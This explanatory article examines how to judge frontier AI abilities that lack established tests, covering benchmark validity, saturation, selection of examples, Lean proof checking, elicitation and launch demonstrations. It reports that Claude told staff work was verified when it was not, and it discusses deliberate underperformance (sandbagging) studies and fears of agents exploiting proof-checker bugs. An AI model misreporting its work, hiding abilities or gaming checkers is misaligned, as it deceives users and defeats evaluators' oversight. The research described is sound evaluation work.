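# Assessing abilities of frontier AI models that have no established test

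## Capabilities, benchmarks and the period before a test exists

In June 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, said its protein designers had used a new model, Claude Mythos 5, to speed up parts of drug design about tenfold. There was no standard test of that ability.

New AI models can often do things that earlier ones could not and that nobody has yet built a systematic way to measure. The first evidence of these abilities comes from launch demonstrations, customers' stories and people trying the model for themselves. This evidence is easy to dismiss or overrate. How much weight it deserves depends on the exact claim and on what a proper test would have added.

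### The basic terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Mythos 5 was one in June 2026, and the label passes to other models as they overtake it. A capability is something a model can do under suitable conditions, whether or not it tends to do it. A model that can write Latin verse has that capability even if it answers in English until a user asks otherwise. Elicitation is the term evaluators use for bringing out a model's best performance.

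Much of that work goes into the harness, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. Earlier Claude models struggled to play the video game Pokémon FireRed even in harnesses with extra helper tools. Claude Fable 5, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5 with more safeguards, finished the game in a minimal harness that gave it only screenshots. Changing the harness can also greatly change the same model's score. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a forerunner of Mythos 5, reports that the older Claude Opus 4.6 made a piece of low-level code run 190 times faster in the standard harness and 427 times faster in an experimental one. Claims about what a model can do therefore nearly always describe the model in a particular harness.

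A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, used to compare models. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) uses GSM8K as an example. GSM8K was designed to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning. Its tasks are grade-school word problems, and an answer counts as right only if it matches the key exactly. Construct validity is the degree to which a benchmark score is evidence of the ability it is meant to measure. It can fail for mundane reasons. For example, the AIME, an American mathematics exam, forbids calculators and so uses numbers that are easy to handle, which makes a good score weak evidence of skill at arithmetic with large numbers. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks from conference papers published up to 2024. Only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence of construct validity, and fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world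 tasks.

A benchmark also stops being useful when it no longer separates the best models, which is known as saturation. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a saturation index, exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the first- and fifth-place models' scores divided by the standard error of that gap. The index is near 1 when the gap is small relative to its standard error and near 0 when it is large.

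Suppose a benchmark has 400 questions and the first and fifth models score 95% and 93%. To reduce the effect of test size, Akhtar and colleagues use the square root of the number of questions, here 20, in the formula. This gives a standard error of about 7.5 percentage points, an R of 0.27 and an index of 0.93, which they class as very high saturation. With the full 400 in the formula, the index would be 0.24, which they class as low. Their headline result, that 29 of 60 benchmarks had saturated, depends on this choice. When they repeated the calculation with full test sizes, fewer than a fifth of the benchmarks stayed in the same class, although the ranking from least to most saturated barely changed. The finding that older benchmarks are more saturated should therefore be less sensitive to this choice than the count is.

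Several models can score above humans on a test and still differ measurably from one another, so reaching human performance does not by itself mean the test is saturated.

### Four claims in one sentence

"The model can build a website" can mean at least four things, and people who argue about it are often defending different ones.

As an existence claim, "the model can build a website" means that it has built a working one at least once, under some conditions. One well-documented example is enough to support this. As a reliability claim, it means something like "given a one-paragraph brief from a small business, the model produces a working site nine times in ten", and testing that requires a defined class of briefs and many attempts. A comparative claim is about how the model performs against a professional designer, a template service or another model working from the same briefs. A benefit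 claim is about the effect on the user, such as a bakery getting its site a week sooner or taking more orders through it.

None of these claims establishes another. A model can beat every rival on average and still fail half the time. A reliable model may bring no benefit if the owner spends as long correcting the site as building it from a template would have taken. A model that fails four times in five can still save time if its failures are quick to spot. Anthropic's statement about drug design was a benefit claim. Those usually take the most work to establish, because someone has to find out what would have happened without the model.

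### How a score can mislead

Even when a benchmark exists, its score can overstate or understate a model's ability. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues point out in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) that a task precise enough to score automatically is also precise enough to train on. Developers increasingly train models on exercises that resemble benchmark tasks, so a high score may reflect practice at that kind of exercise more than skill at the messier work the benchmark is meant to represent. Test questions also sometimes leak into the training data.

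Scores come out too low when a model fails for incidental reasons. An agent (a model that acts through tools over many steps) may be able to do a job but get stopped by a CAPTCHA or a request limit. Small budgets also lower scores. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of work at a computer's command line, Mythos Preview scored 82% under the standard time limits. When Anthropic corrected some of the tasks and raised the time limit to four hours, about four times the usual, the score rose to 92.1%. About ten points of the model's apparent inability therefore came from the test, but Anthropic made both changes at once, so its figures don't show how much each contributed.

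One benchmark can contain both errors. In SWE-bench Verified, models fix real faults in open-source software, and OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped using it. Every model OpenAI probed could reproduce some of the original fixes or problem texts from memory, which raises scores. OpenAI also asked experienced engineers to audit 138 problems that one of its models often failed, and they found material flaws in 59.4% of them. Many of these flaws were tests that reject correct solutions, which lowers scores. Because OpenAI chose these problems for their failures, the rate cannot be assumed to hold for all 500 problems in the benchmark. The published figures do not show which error is larger.

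Benchmark questions can leak into a model's training data without inflating its score by much. Anthropic found that its training data contained most of the question-and-answer pairs from CharXiv Reasoning, a benchmark about reading charts. It rewrote 100 items so that the right answers changed. Mythos Preview and two rival models all did better on the rewritten items than on the originals, so memorisation is unlikely to explain their scores. This check takes work and is not always possible. For MMMU-Pro, another benchmark with images, Anthropic could not readily write enough fair variants, so it left the result out.

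### What a systematic test needs

To build a test, a tester must first define the ability. Bean and colleagues found that 78.2% of benchmark papers defined what they measured, but that nearly half of those definitions were contested. For website building, the tester must decide whether a page only has to load or must also work on a phone, and whether to judge its design for taste. Years of use have settled many such questions for established skills, but for a new skill the tester has to guess which parts will matter.

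The tester then needs a sample of tasks that represents the whole class. Old exams and fault reports supply plenty of tasks for familiar abilities, but models may have already seen them. In the review by Bean and colleagues, 12.3% of the benchmarks used only data that was readily available. For an unfamiliar ability, someone has to write the tasks or find private ones. Anthropic used unpublished candidates from the company Dyno Therapeutics to test whether Mythos 5 could predict how a genetic change affects the assembly of a virus's outer shell, a step in designing gene therapies.

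The slowest part of building a test tends to be producing an answer key or assembling a panel of judges. To make SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 problems and kept 500, yet the audit described above still found bad ones. OpenAI then recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that benchmark and estimating that about 30% of its tasks were broken (*Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*). Software is relatively easy to grade because a computer can run the tests, whereas judging the look of a website requires people and testing a designed protein requires a laboratory.

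A score is also hard to interpret without a human baseline, and only 32.4% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed compared models with one. A fair comparison requires sufficiently skilled people to do the same tasks under stated conditions. Testers outside Anthropic gave Mythos Preview an unpublished machine-learning problem, and the model rediscovered four of the problem's five key insights. Nobody had timed a person on the full problem, so the testers could only estimate, from a simplified version, that an experienced engineer would need between several days and a week to get as far.

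Finally, long tasks are expensive to run. Kapoor and colleagues spent about $1,000 on having an agent publish one iPhone app, in what they call an open-world evaluation, and Anthropic spent about $20,000 on having agents write one compiler (a program that translates code into a form a machine can run). At the lower price, running 300 such tasks once would cost $300,000 for each model. Benchmark designers therefore favour short, cheap tasks, which can't reveal a new ability that appears only over days of work.

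A finished test may not stay useful for long. On the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro, the best pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If OpenAI's estimate of broken tasks is right, 80.3% is higher than the share of sound tasks, so models must have passed some broken ones.

### Capabilities that nobody listed

Delay of this kind matters most where developers test for danger. Several developers, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have published safety frameworks that name in advance the capabilities that would call for stronger safeguards. A typical example is the ability to help someone with basic technical training make a biological weapon. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, published in 2025 by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes the resulting tests as focused on "whether a model has any of the prespecified capabilities".

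The Frontier Model Forum's report describes three ways to assess whether a new model could help someone cause serious harm. Assessors may compare it with an earlier model that they already judge safe. They may test for a "bottleneck" skill, which experts think a novice lacks and would need to cause serious harm. Or they may simulate much of an attack, with and without the model's help. All three methods depend on someone having thought of the danger beforehand. The Forum concedes that experts may pick the wrong bottleneck, so a model can fail the test and still help an attacker in a way that nobody examined. It also accepts that a qualitatively new ability may need its own assessment, even if the model's results on the usual benchmarks are unremarkable.

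Working from a list is reasonable, because assessors cannot test for everything and criteria written down beforehand are harder to adjust to suit the results. Many developers also start a fuller assessment whenever performance rises by a set amount, partly to catch abilities they did not foresee. The frameworks exist to prevent severe harm, so it would be unreasonable to expect them to detect an ability such as web design.

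The boundary is less clear in biology. Anthropic had not explicitly trained its models for the virus-shell task, yet they did better than specialised protein models. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus, and Anthropic cited the result when it explained why Fable 5 passes most biology and chemistry requests to a weaker model. Someone had thought to check for this ability, whereas the trigger based on rising performance is meant for abilities nobody has thought to check for. That trigger works only while benchmark scores still have room to rise.

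By April 2026, Anthropic had reported that Claude Mythos Preview "saturates many of our most concrete, objectively-scored evaluations". To judge the model's risks, it fell back on trends in performance and reports from its own staff. It called the trends highly noisy and backward-looking, and the staff reports subjective and not necessarily reliable.

One example is the question of whether Mythos Preview could automate AI research. Anthropic had used a suite of research tasks to show that models could not do this, but Mythos Preview, like the models just before it, exceeded the suite's thresholds, so the suite could no longer rule the ability out. An index combining hundreds of benchmarks had too few hard items to place the model precisely. On that index, progress appeared to have sped up by a factor of between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on where the analysts split the trend. In a survey of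 18 staff, one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it even odds of doing so after three more months of work on its harness. Anthropic suspected that a follow-up conversation would have lowered those numbers, but it did not hold one.

It concluded, with less confidence than for any earlier model, that the model was below the threshold, mainly because people who used it every day did not find it close to replacing them. Outsiders cannot check that judgement, and the company making it has a stake in the answer. The outside testers who used the machine-learning problem provide some support, because they saw similar weaknesses: the model judged the quality of its own ideas poorly and drew overconfident conclusions.

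Anthropic also followed up several early reports from its staff that the model had made a major research contribution on its own. In each case the contribution was real, but it was smaller than it first seemed or of a different kind. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. Because Anthropic followed up only reports of success, it could identify exaggerated reports but not abilities that its staff had missed.

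## What one success or a run of failures can show

A single genuine success shows that a model can do a task under the conditions of that trial. If a model has once built a working booking site from a one-line request, for example, later failures do not undo that evidence. A run of failures is weaker evidence that a model lacks an ability. It sets an upper limit on the model's success rate under the conditions tried, but a different prompt, a larger budget or one more attempt may still produce a success.

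### How much a run of failures rules out

If a model succeeds at a task with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance that it fails n times in a row is (1 − p)^n. After n straight failures, a tester can rule out, at 95% confidence, every value of p that makes this chance smaller than 5%. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives an upper limit of p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For more than about 20 attempts, this is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A hundred failures in a row are therefore consistent with a success rate of up to about 3%.

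A rate that low can still matter. The chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k, so a model that succeeds 1% of the time has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. One tester who makes 100 attempts has a 37% chance of seeing no successes, but if ten testers make 100 attempts each, at least one of them will almost certainly see a success. If a computer can easily check each result, a user can run the model until it succeeds, but the ability may be useless if a person has to inspect 99 bad results for each good one.

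*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) provides real data to try these formulas on. The paper uses a fixed list of 68 conjectures, all open in August 2026 and most posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Five models got one attempt at each, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. A model had to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved two conjectures, and the other four models resolved none.

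A score of zero out of 68 puts a model's average success rate on this list below 4.3%. Astra's rate was 2.9%, and a model with that rate on every conjecture would score zero about 13% of the time. The scores alone are therefore fairly weak evidence that Astra is better than any particular other model.

Adamczewski and Bloom also reran Astra on the same conjectures, less systematically and with varying budgets. Counting all its attempts, Astra resolved one of its two conjectures six times out of six and the other four times out of four, always for less than $300. Its success rate was evidently high on those two and much lower on most of the rest, which can't be seen from the 3% average.

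This also limits what the formula for k attempts can predict. Two models that each solve about 1% of tasks with a single attempt per task can score very differently with 100 attempts per task. A model that has a 1% chance on every task will solve about 63% of them, while a model that always solves one task in a hundred and never solves the others will still solve only 1%.

A few failures on any one conjecture show very little. Three failures in a row are compatible with a success rate of up to 63%, and five with a rate of up to 45%. Astra resolved each of two further conjectures in only one of three attempts, so a tester who stopped after one attempt would probably have recorded a failure.

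Astra also attempted 56 conjectures between two and five times each without success, 172 attempts in all. These failures don't show that its success rate on them is below 1.7% (3 divided by 172), because that bound holds only for a set of attempts chosen before anyone knew the results. The 56 are part of what remained after Adamczewski and Bloom had set aside the conjectures that Astra resolved, and selecting failures is as misleading as selecting successes.

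Some recorded failures have little to do with the model. *h1* (2026), a paper on automated theorem proving, reports 16 runs on another Erdős problem, number 125. All 16 ended in timeout errors from the Lean software and counted as failures. The formula gives a ceiling of 17%, which is fair for that system with that software but a poor guide to what the underlying model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, can do, because a different agent using the same model had already solved the problem. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that scores on their own test may also substantially understate mathematical ability. A model may find a correct argument but fail to write it in Lean, perhaps because Lean's library lacks some standard result.

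### Chosen examples

People seldom see a random sample of a new model's work. They see the examples that somebody chose to show.

Suppose a viewer thinks a model is equally likely to be strong, with a 60% success rate at some task, or weak, with a 5% rate. The developer announces a single trial beforehand, and the model succeeds. A strong model is 12 times as likely as a weak one to succeed (0.60 divided by 0.05), so the viewer should now be 92% confident that the model is strong.

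Now suppose the developer makes 50 attempts in private and shows only the best. The strong model is all but certain to have a success to show. The weak model has one with probability 1 − 0.95^50, which is also 92%. The ratio drops from 12 to about 1.08, and the viewer's confidence should rise only from 50% to 52%. Much smaller amounts of selection already do a good deal of damage:

| Attempts behind the example | Chance that the weak model has a success to show | Ratio in favour of "strong" | Confidence in "strong", starting from even odds |
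|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 12 | 92% |
| 5 | 23% | 4.4 | 81% |
| 10 | 40% | 2.5 | 71% |
| 50 | 92% | 1.08 | 52% |

The arithmetic is the same even when nobody intends to mislead, for example if 50 users try the weak model once each and only those who are impressed post the result. A viewer who does not know the number of attempts has to guess which row of the table applies.

In a 2026 lecture on AI and open problems, the mathematician Terence Tao complained that "successes are announced and failures are not" (quoted by Adamczewski and Bloom). *From Solvers to Research* (2026) found that a public register of AI work on Erdős problems had no count of the problems people had attempted.

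Even a published count can mislead. The same paper describes a project that screened 700 conjectures labelled as open and classed 13 as addressed. For eight of the 13, the AI had found a solution already in the literature, and only five solutions seemed to be new. Nor had anyone separately confirmed that all 700 were open. Dividing 13 by 700 therefore does not give the rate at which AI proves open conjectures. Another project produced a more usable figure because it ran an agent on all 353 Erdős statements then available in one Lean collection, which fixed in advance what counted as an attempt. The agent resolved nine, or 2.5%.

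Selection does not weaken the existence claim, because "the model has produced a working site at least once" is true whether it took one attempt or 50. The viewer does need to know whether the success was genuine, meaning that the result is right and that the model produced it without a skilled person guiding it through the hard parts and without a ready-made answer in its training data. Tao listed both human guidance and earlier literature among the things that reports of AI mathematics tend to leave unclear.

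Showing only the best result can undermine even the claim that a model succeeded once. Suppose a model cannot do a task at all, but a hurried reviewer wrongly passes 2% of bad results. Over 50 attempts, the chance that at least one bad result passes is 1 − 0.98^50, or 64%, and the developer would show that one. Because searching for the best example also tends to find the reviewer's mistakes, the chosen example needs a stricter check the more attempts there were.

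### The Riemann hypothesis, where the result carries its own proof

One recent result passed about as strict a check as possible. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the points where a certain function equals zero, which govern how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, far more than any person could read. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct.

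Nobody had to trust Alpöge or Claude to accept the theorem, and the number of earlier failed attempts does not affect it. But "checked in Lean" covers several separate checks. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about mathematics in Lean, lists four questions to ask about such a proof, and the Lean and Mathlib communities went through them one by one.

The first question is whether the statement in Lean means what mathematicians mean by it. Xena gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false. Lean's natural numbers include zero, so 0³ + 0³ = 0³ is a counterexample. Lean accepts the false version as well formed, and only a reader who knows the language would notice the mistake. The Riemann hypothesis was an easy case because its statement takes a few lines and was part of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, where experts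 had vetted it.

Alpöge's code has to compile, and dozens of people confirmed that it does. It also has to prove the exact theorem stated in Mathlib. Two independent tools compared that theorem with the one in the code and found them identical.

Finally, the proof has to be valid. Sutherland (2026) logged the checks as they finished in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. All 175,187 modules of the proof passed, and its main theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms, so they did not depend on any extra assumption. One independently written checker accepted the whole proof in 28 minutes.

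Several checkers were needed because any one of them might have a bug. Breitner (2026) recounts in *Riemann con leche* that AI models became very good at finding such bugs during 2026, and people began to worry that an AI agent might exploit one instead of finding a real proof. Breitner had not seen an agent try this unprompted, but he had just built a checker with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof, and the community used it on Alpöge's code.

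Other Lean files need more caution. OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. According to Xena, the code in about 38 of those cases does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper presents a full proof of a conjecture open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw only that the paper came with Lean code could easily assume that the code covered the full proof.

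The certificate for the Riemann hypothesis verifies the theorem but doesn't show how the work was divided. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports Alpöge's account that he directed the project towards a promising approach, and that Claude then made technical advances beyond his command of some of the mathematics. This shows that a mathematician like Alpöge, working with an internal version of Claude, can prove the Riemann hypothesis, but not whether Claude could have done so alone or how often such projects succeed. The Erdős problems are less famous, but those results are better evidence of what a model can do alone because Astra worked without human guidance.

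Few other results can be checked so completely, even in mathematics. HorizonMath, a benchmark of open problems, accepts some formulas because they match a known value to many decimal places, but its makers advise treating these as conjectures until they are proved. The First Proof project, which asks AI systems for proofs in ordinary mathematical prose, needed thirty expert referees to judge 39 submissions, and this work has to be repeated for each new system.

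No program can fully verify a website the way Lean verifies a proof. A computer can confirm that the buttons work, but people have to judge whether the design is good, and they will disagree. A designed protein needs a laboratory assay, which can give a false positive. In both cases, one success is only as convincing as the judge or the assay, and the number of attempts behind it matters again.

### How evaluators bring out a model's best

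A failure shows a model's limits only under the conditions tried, so evaluators make those conditions as favourable as they can before drawing conclusions. The easiest method is to change the prompt. An evaluator may ask the model to plan first, split the task into parts or follow a worked example. Evaluators can also give the model tools, such as a command line to test its work or a web browser to look things up.

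With repeated sampling, the model produces many answers and the evaluator, a program or the model itself picks the best. The best of many answers is usually better than a typical one, which is why selected examples can mislead and also why repeated sampling helps when the selector can recognise a good answer. Fine-tuning changes the model itself through extra training, either on correct examples or with rewards for good attempts.

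The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which these methods produced gains comparable to training with five to twenty times as much computing power. The Institute, a British government body that tests frontier models, considers current elicitation methods often inconsistent and hard to transfer between models or tasks. Under its protocol, researchers should establish a baseline, run a pilot study and keep test material out of any training data. They should also look for and fix obvious failures, such as a model misusing a tool, before recording a score. The Institute has its researchers report both the techniques that worked and those that did not, so that colleagues do not repeat the failed ones.

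The Institute also uses elicitation to represent different kinds of attacker. Some could build an elaborate harness and pay for thousands of attempts, and others could do little more than type a question. The most a model can do therefore depends on who is using it.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, measured how much a small token budget can lower a model's score. They gave six models far more tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) than evaluators normally allow and let them submit answers repeatedly. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, raising the budget from one million tokens to ten million added 11.7 percentage points on average, though the gain varied widely between models and the sample had only 12 problems. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, a larger budget added 11.9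 points. On SWE-Bench Pro, where the usual budget is already generous, the gain was 0.3 points.

On most of the benchmarks, a run counted as a success if any of up to 999 submissions was right, so the scores come close to showing only that the model can produce a right answer at least once. In half the runs, the model also learned after each submission whether it was correct, which few users could tell it. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting added 25.2 points with this feedback and 9.3 without. Another language model graded that test, so some of the gain could come from wrong answers that the grader eventually accepted.

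McFadyen and colleagues count a task as within a model's reach only if at least two independent runs succeed, which guards against luck. With five runs, a model whose true success rate on a task is 5% would succeed at least once 23% of the time, but twice or more only about 2% of the time. The rule is a sensible compromise, although on a test of 100 such tasks, about two would still be counted as within reach by chance.

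To tell whether a larger budget would help, they also divide the points gained over the last doubling of the budget by the base-10 logarithm of 2, about 0.30, which gives the rate of improvement per tenfold increase. They regard a rate below one point as weak growth. A score that rises from 60% to 61% over the last doubling is still improving at 3.3 points per tenfold increase, so 61% should not be read as the model's limit. On a set of 71 hacking exercises, all ten models tested were still improving at the largest budget, 50 million tokens per run. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early while newer ones generally kept improving, so a fixed budget may understate the abilities of new models more than those of old ones.

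A strict spending limit can hide a model's successes, as it did with the Erdős conjectures. During the main test, Astra disproved a conjecture that Erdős had made in 1931, but the result did not count towards its score because it cost $405. The extra attempts raised Astra's total from two conjectures to five, and the spending from roughly $20,000 to over $220,000.

### Models with a known hidden ability

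An evaluator cannot tell from any of this whether some ability remains hidden, because nobody knows the true limit of an ordinary model. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, avoided this problem by hiding abilities on purpose. They trained models to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it did not. They then tried to recover the ability without the password. Because they knew the score with the password, they could measure how much each technique recovered.

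On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, fine-tuning on a single correct demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. One example cannot teach a model to program, so the model must already have had the ability. Multiple-choice tasks required a few hundred examples, perhaps because each one contains little information. Training on one kind of problem could also recover performance on other kinds, including some hidden behind a different password.

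The quality of the demonstrations mattered a great deal. When Greenblatt and colleagues used answers from a weaker model, the locked models surpassed that model but fell short of their full ability, however many examples they were given. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its own good attempts, often recovered most of the performance, but it too needed a reasonable starting point.

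*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest to detect sandbagging, which is when a model conceals its true capabilities during a test. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed unless they saw a password, and gave the three harmless ones odd habits as decoys. A second team spent 160 person-hours trying to identify the sandbagging models by reading transcripts, varying prompts and examining the models' internal activity. It classified one of the five correctly, missing one sandbagging model and accusing all three harmless ones. In a further 80 hours, when it could also train the models, it classified two of the five correctly.

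The same training worked much better as elicitation. One correct demonstration of the test task restored full performance in every sandbagging model. It sometimes improved the harmless models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been hiding something. That ambiguity is acceptable to an evaluator who only needs a ceiling, because only the score after training matters for that purpose. Training on other tasks, where the models had not been underperforming, did not restore the hidden ability.

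These results call for some caution. Taylor and colleagues built all their sandbagging models from one base model and tested them on questions with clear answers. They also warn that a password lock may be easier to undo than underperformance that comes from a model's own goals or reasoning. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) also uses a tougher lock, in which the model's internal representations, and not just its answers, are trained to differ when the password is missing. Its method needs neither the password nor demonstrations, and starts from the partial recovery achieved by writing the opening words of the model's answer for it.

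### When a ceiling deserves trust

These experiments suggest that a low score is good evidence that a model lacks an ability if three conditions hold. First, the evaluator fine-tuned the model on correct demonstrations of the same task that were at least as good as anything the model could do itself. Second, the score stopped rising as the budget grew. Third, the evaluator is at least as skilled and well funded as the people whose use of the model is in question. Even then, the measured limit applies only to the model in today's harnesses. If the developer has released the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), anyone can later apply a technique that did not exist when the evaluator ran the test.

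The first condition becomes harder to meet as models improve. People cannot demonstrate a skill they do not have, and a model may do a task best in a way no person would think of. Reinforcement learning does not need demonstrations, but it can only reward strategies the model tries. A model underperforming on purpose could avoid its best strategies throughout training, so that they never earned a reward. It could also underperform only on one sensitive task, and training on the other tasks might then not affect the hidden ability.

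The most dependable technique in these experiments needs at least one correct demonstration of the task and a way to score the attempts that follow. An evaluator may have neither for an ability that has no established test.

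## Developers' demonstrations and early users' reports

In the first days after a launch, most of the evidence about a new ability comes from the developer. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, it published benchmark scores and described six feats in software, games and biology, most of which had no standard test. The evidence for these feats varies a good deal.

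| Feat | Who judged it | Compared with | Attempts reported | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stripe's code migration | Stripe, a customer | An estimate of over two months' work for a team | One migration | Existence, and benefit if the estimate is right |
| Finishing Pokémon FireRed | The game itself | Earlier Claude models with more help | One finished run, tries unknown | Existence |
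| Using memory in Slay the Spire | The game's results | Claude Opus 4.8 | Unknown | Comparative |
| Drug design | Anthropic's protein designers | Skilled human operators; no stated baseline for the tenfold speed-up | 14 protein targets | Existence, with weak support for comparative and benefit claims |
| Biological hypotheses | Anthropic's scientists, blinded | Opus-class models | Unknown | Comparative |
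| Genomics model | Anthropic | A model published in *Science* | One project | Existence |

### A large migration in a day

Stripe, a payments company, reported that Fable 5 had carried out a migration (moving existing code to a new language, library or convention) across a codebase of 50 million lines in one day. The job would have taken a whole team more than two months by hand. Stripe is a fairly good judge because its business depends on the code. But Anthropic does not say what the migration was, how many lines the model changed, how long people spent checking them or whether Stripe put the result into use.

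The size of the codebase is a poor guide to the difficulty of the job. Stripe's *Formatting an entire 25 million line codebase overnight* describes how two engineers did this with an ordinary formatting program and no AI. Stripe's *Migrating millions of lines of code to TypeScript* reports that a conversion tool changed more than 3.7 million lines in a single batch. Those tools had to be built first, and the formatter was six years old by then. If the Fable 5 migration was similarly mechanical, the right comparison is with the time it takes to write such a tool, which could be shorter or longer than two months. If the migration needed separate judgement in thousands of places, the right comparison is with work by hand, and the result is remarkable.

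It also matters who checked the work. For the two models' system card, Anthropic reviewed 886 everyday uses of a nearly final version by its own staff. In 16 of them, Claude reported work as done or verified when it was not. It told one user that a rebuilt reporting workflow was "verified end-to-end", but it had never run the workflow, which failed as soon as the user ran it. Anthropic used Claude to find these cases, so the count may be off. Still, the review gives the number of failures out of a known total, which none of the customers' stories does.

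Cognition, a company that makes coding agents, had a similar experience with an earlier model. In Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, it recalls a database migration that an Opus model technically finished, but with a series of subtle bugs. Cognition built its own test, FrontierCode, because existing benchmarks rewarded code that passed the tests but was not good enough for a real codebase. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* gives Fable 5's score on FrontierCode as 29.3%, against 13.4% for Opus 4.8 and 5.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Stripe's success is compatible with both Fable 5's large lead and its low score, because one well-suited job reveals little about how a model will do on the average hard one.

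Other customers ran their own tests. IMC, a trading firm, said that Fable 5 did very well on nearly all of its trading-analysis evaluations. A private test like this is better evidence than a general impression, and its questions are less likely to have leaked into the training data. But outsiders can't see the questions, and Anthropic chose which customers' comments to publish.

Independent early users have less reason to praise a new model. Pixelhop's *Our first real test of Fable 5* describes a smaller migration that would have cost about $476 at the standard usage price. The writer was impressed but would probably not pay that for the same job again, because Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5 could also have done it quickly with somewhat more guidance. This is one person's guess, but unlike Stripe's figure, it addresses how much better the new model is than the one a customer already has.

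Later migrations make it unlikely that Stripe's was a fluke. Anthropic has since reported that its developers used Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 to move ten code packages to new languages in a month. One of these projects produced a million lines of code in less than two weeks. Anthropic does not say whether any attempts were abandoned, so its report is much stronger evidence that the models can complete such migrations than that they do so reliably.

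### Two games

The FireRed run is good evidence that Fable 5 can finish the game, provided the conditions were as Anthropic described, because it is easy to tell whether a game has been finished. Anthropic showed a time-lapse video but did not publish the code, step count, cost or number of attempts.

In *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased*, the blogger qingze describes building a harness of about 800 lines of code that gave Fable 5 only screenshots and its own notes. The model won the first of the game's eight badges after 1,785 turns, at a cost of $65.40. Qingze estimated that a full playthrough at that pace would take tens of thousands of turns and cost a few thousand dollars. This single run used a Chinese translation of the game and covered only the opening part, but it supports Anthropic's account of how little help the model needs.

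Then qingze read the logs and found that Fable 5 had written in its notes that it needed to fetch an item called Oak's Parcel, 141 turns before it received the item and before anything on the screen had mentioned it. Its instructions were not to rely on what it remembered about Pokémon, but they made little difference, since a model can't easily set aside what it learned from two decades of online guides.

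In *The Brave Wanderer*, qingze tested how Fable 5 would do without a guide by running it in the same harness on a fan-made Pokémon game released in January 2026. In 2,000 turns, the model made as much progress as a person would in 40 to 60 minutes, compared with two and a half to three hours' worth in FireRed. It walked past a healing centre and could not find it again when a quest sent it back hours later.

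Memory explains only part of this gap. The fan-made game opens in a harder maze, as qingze admits, and each game was run only once. An earlier trial on Pokémon Crystal is also harder to explain by memory, because Fable 5 failed three times to get past an early route even though there are plenty of guides to the game. qingze thinks the model remembers Crystal less precisely. A version of FireRed with a rearranged map would be a better test, and qingze plans to try one.

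The baseline is also unreliable. *A year late Claude finally beats Pokemon*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Claude Opus 4.7 had finished a related game, Pokémon Red, in May 2026. By then its harness had new tools for zooming in and storing screenshots, and let the model press more buttons per step. Nobody had run the older models in the new harness, so it is not known how much of the progress came from the model.

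Comparing models from different developers is harder still. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro finished Pokémon Blue in May 2025, a year before Claude's first win, but it used a stronger harness. The length of that run was reported in hours (406) and the length of a run by OpenAI's GPT-5 in steps (6,470), so the lengths can't be compared directly. Each run is evidence of what one model can do in one harness, but the runs can't be used to rank the models.

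Anthropic compared Fable 5 with Opus 4.8 on Slay the Spire, a card game in which the player climbs a tower. Letting the models keep notes in files improved Fable 5's performance three times as much as Opus 4.8's. A larger gain does not necessarily mean better play. If notes raised Fable 5's score from 10 to 40 and Opus 4.8's from 30 to 40, Fable 5 would gain three times as much, but the two models would finish with the same score.

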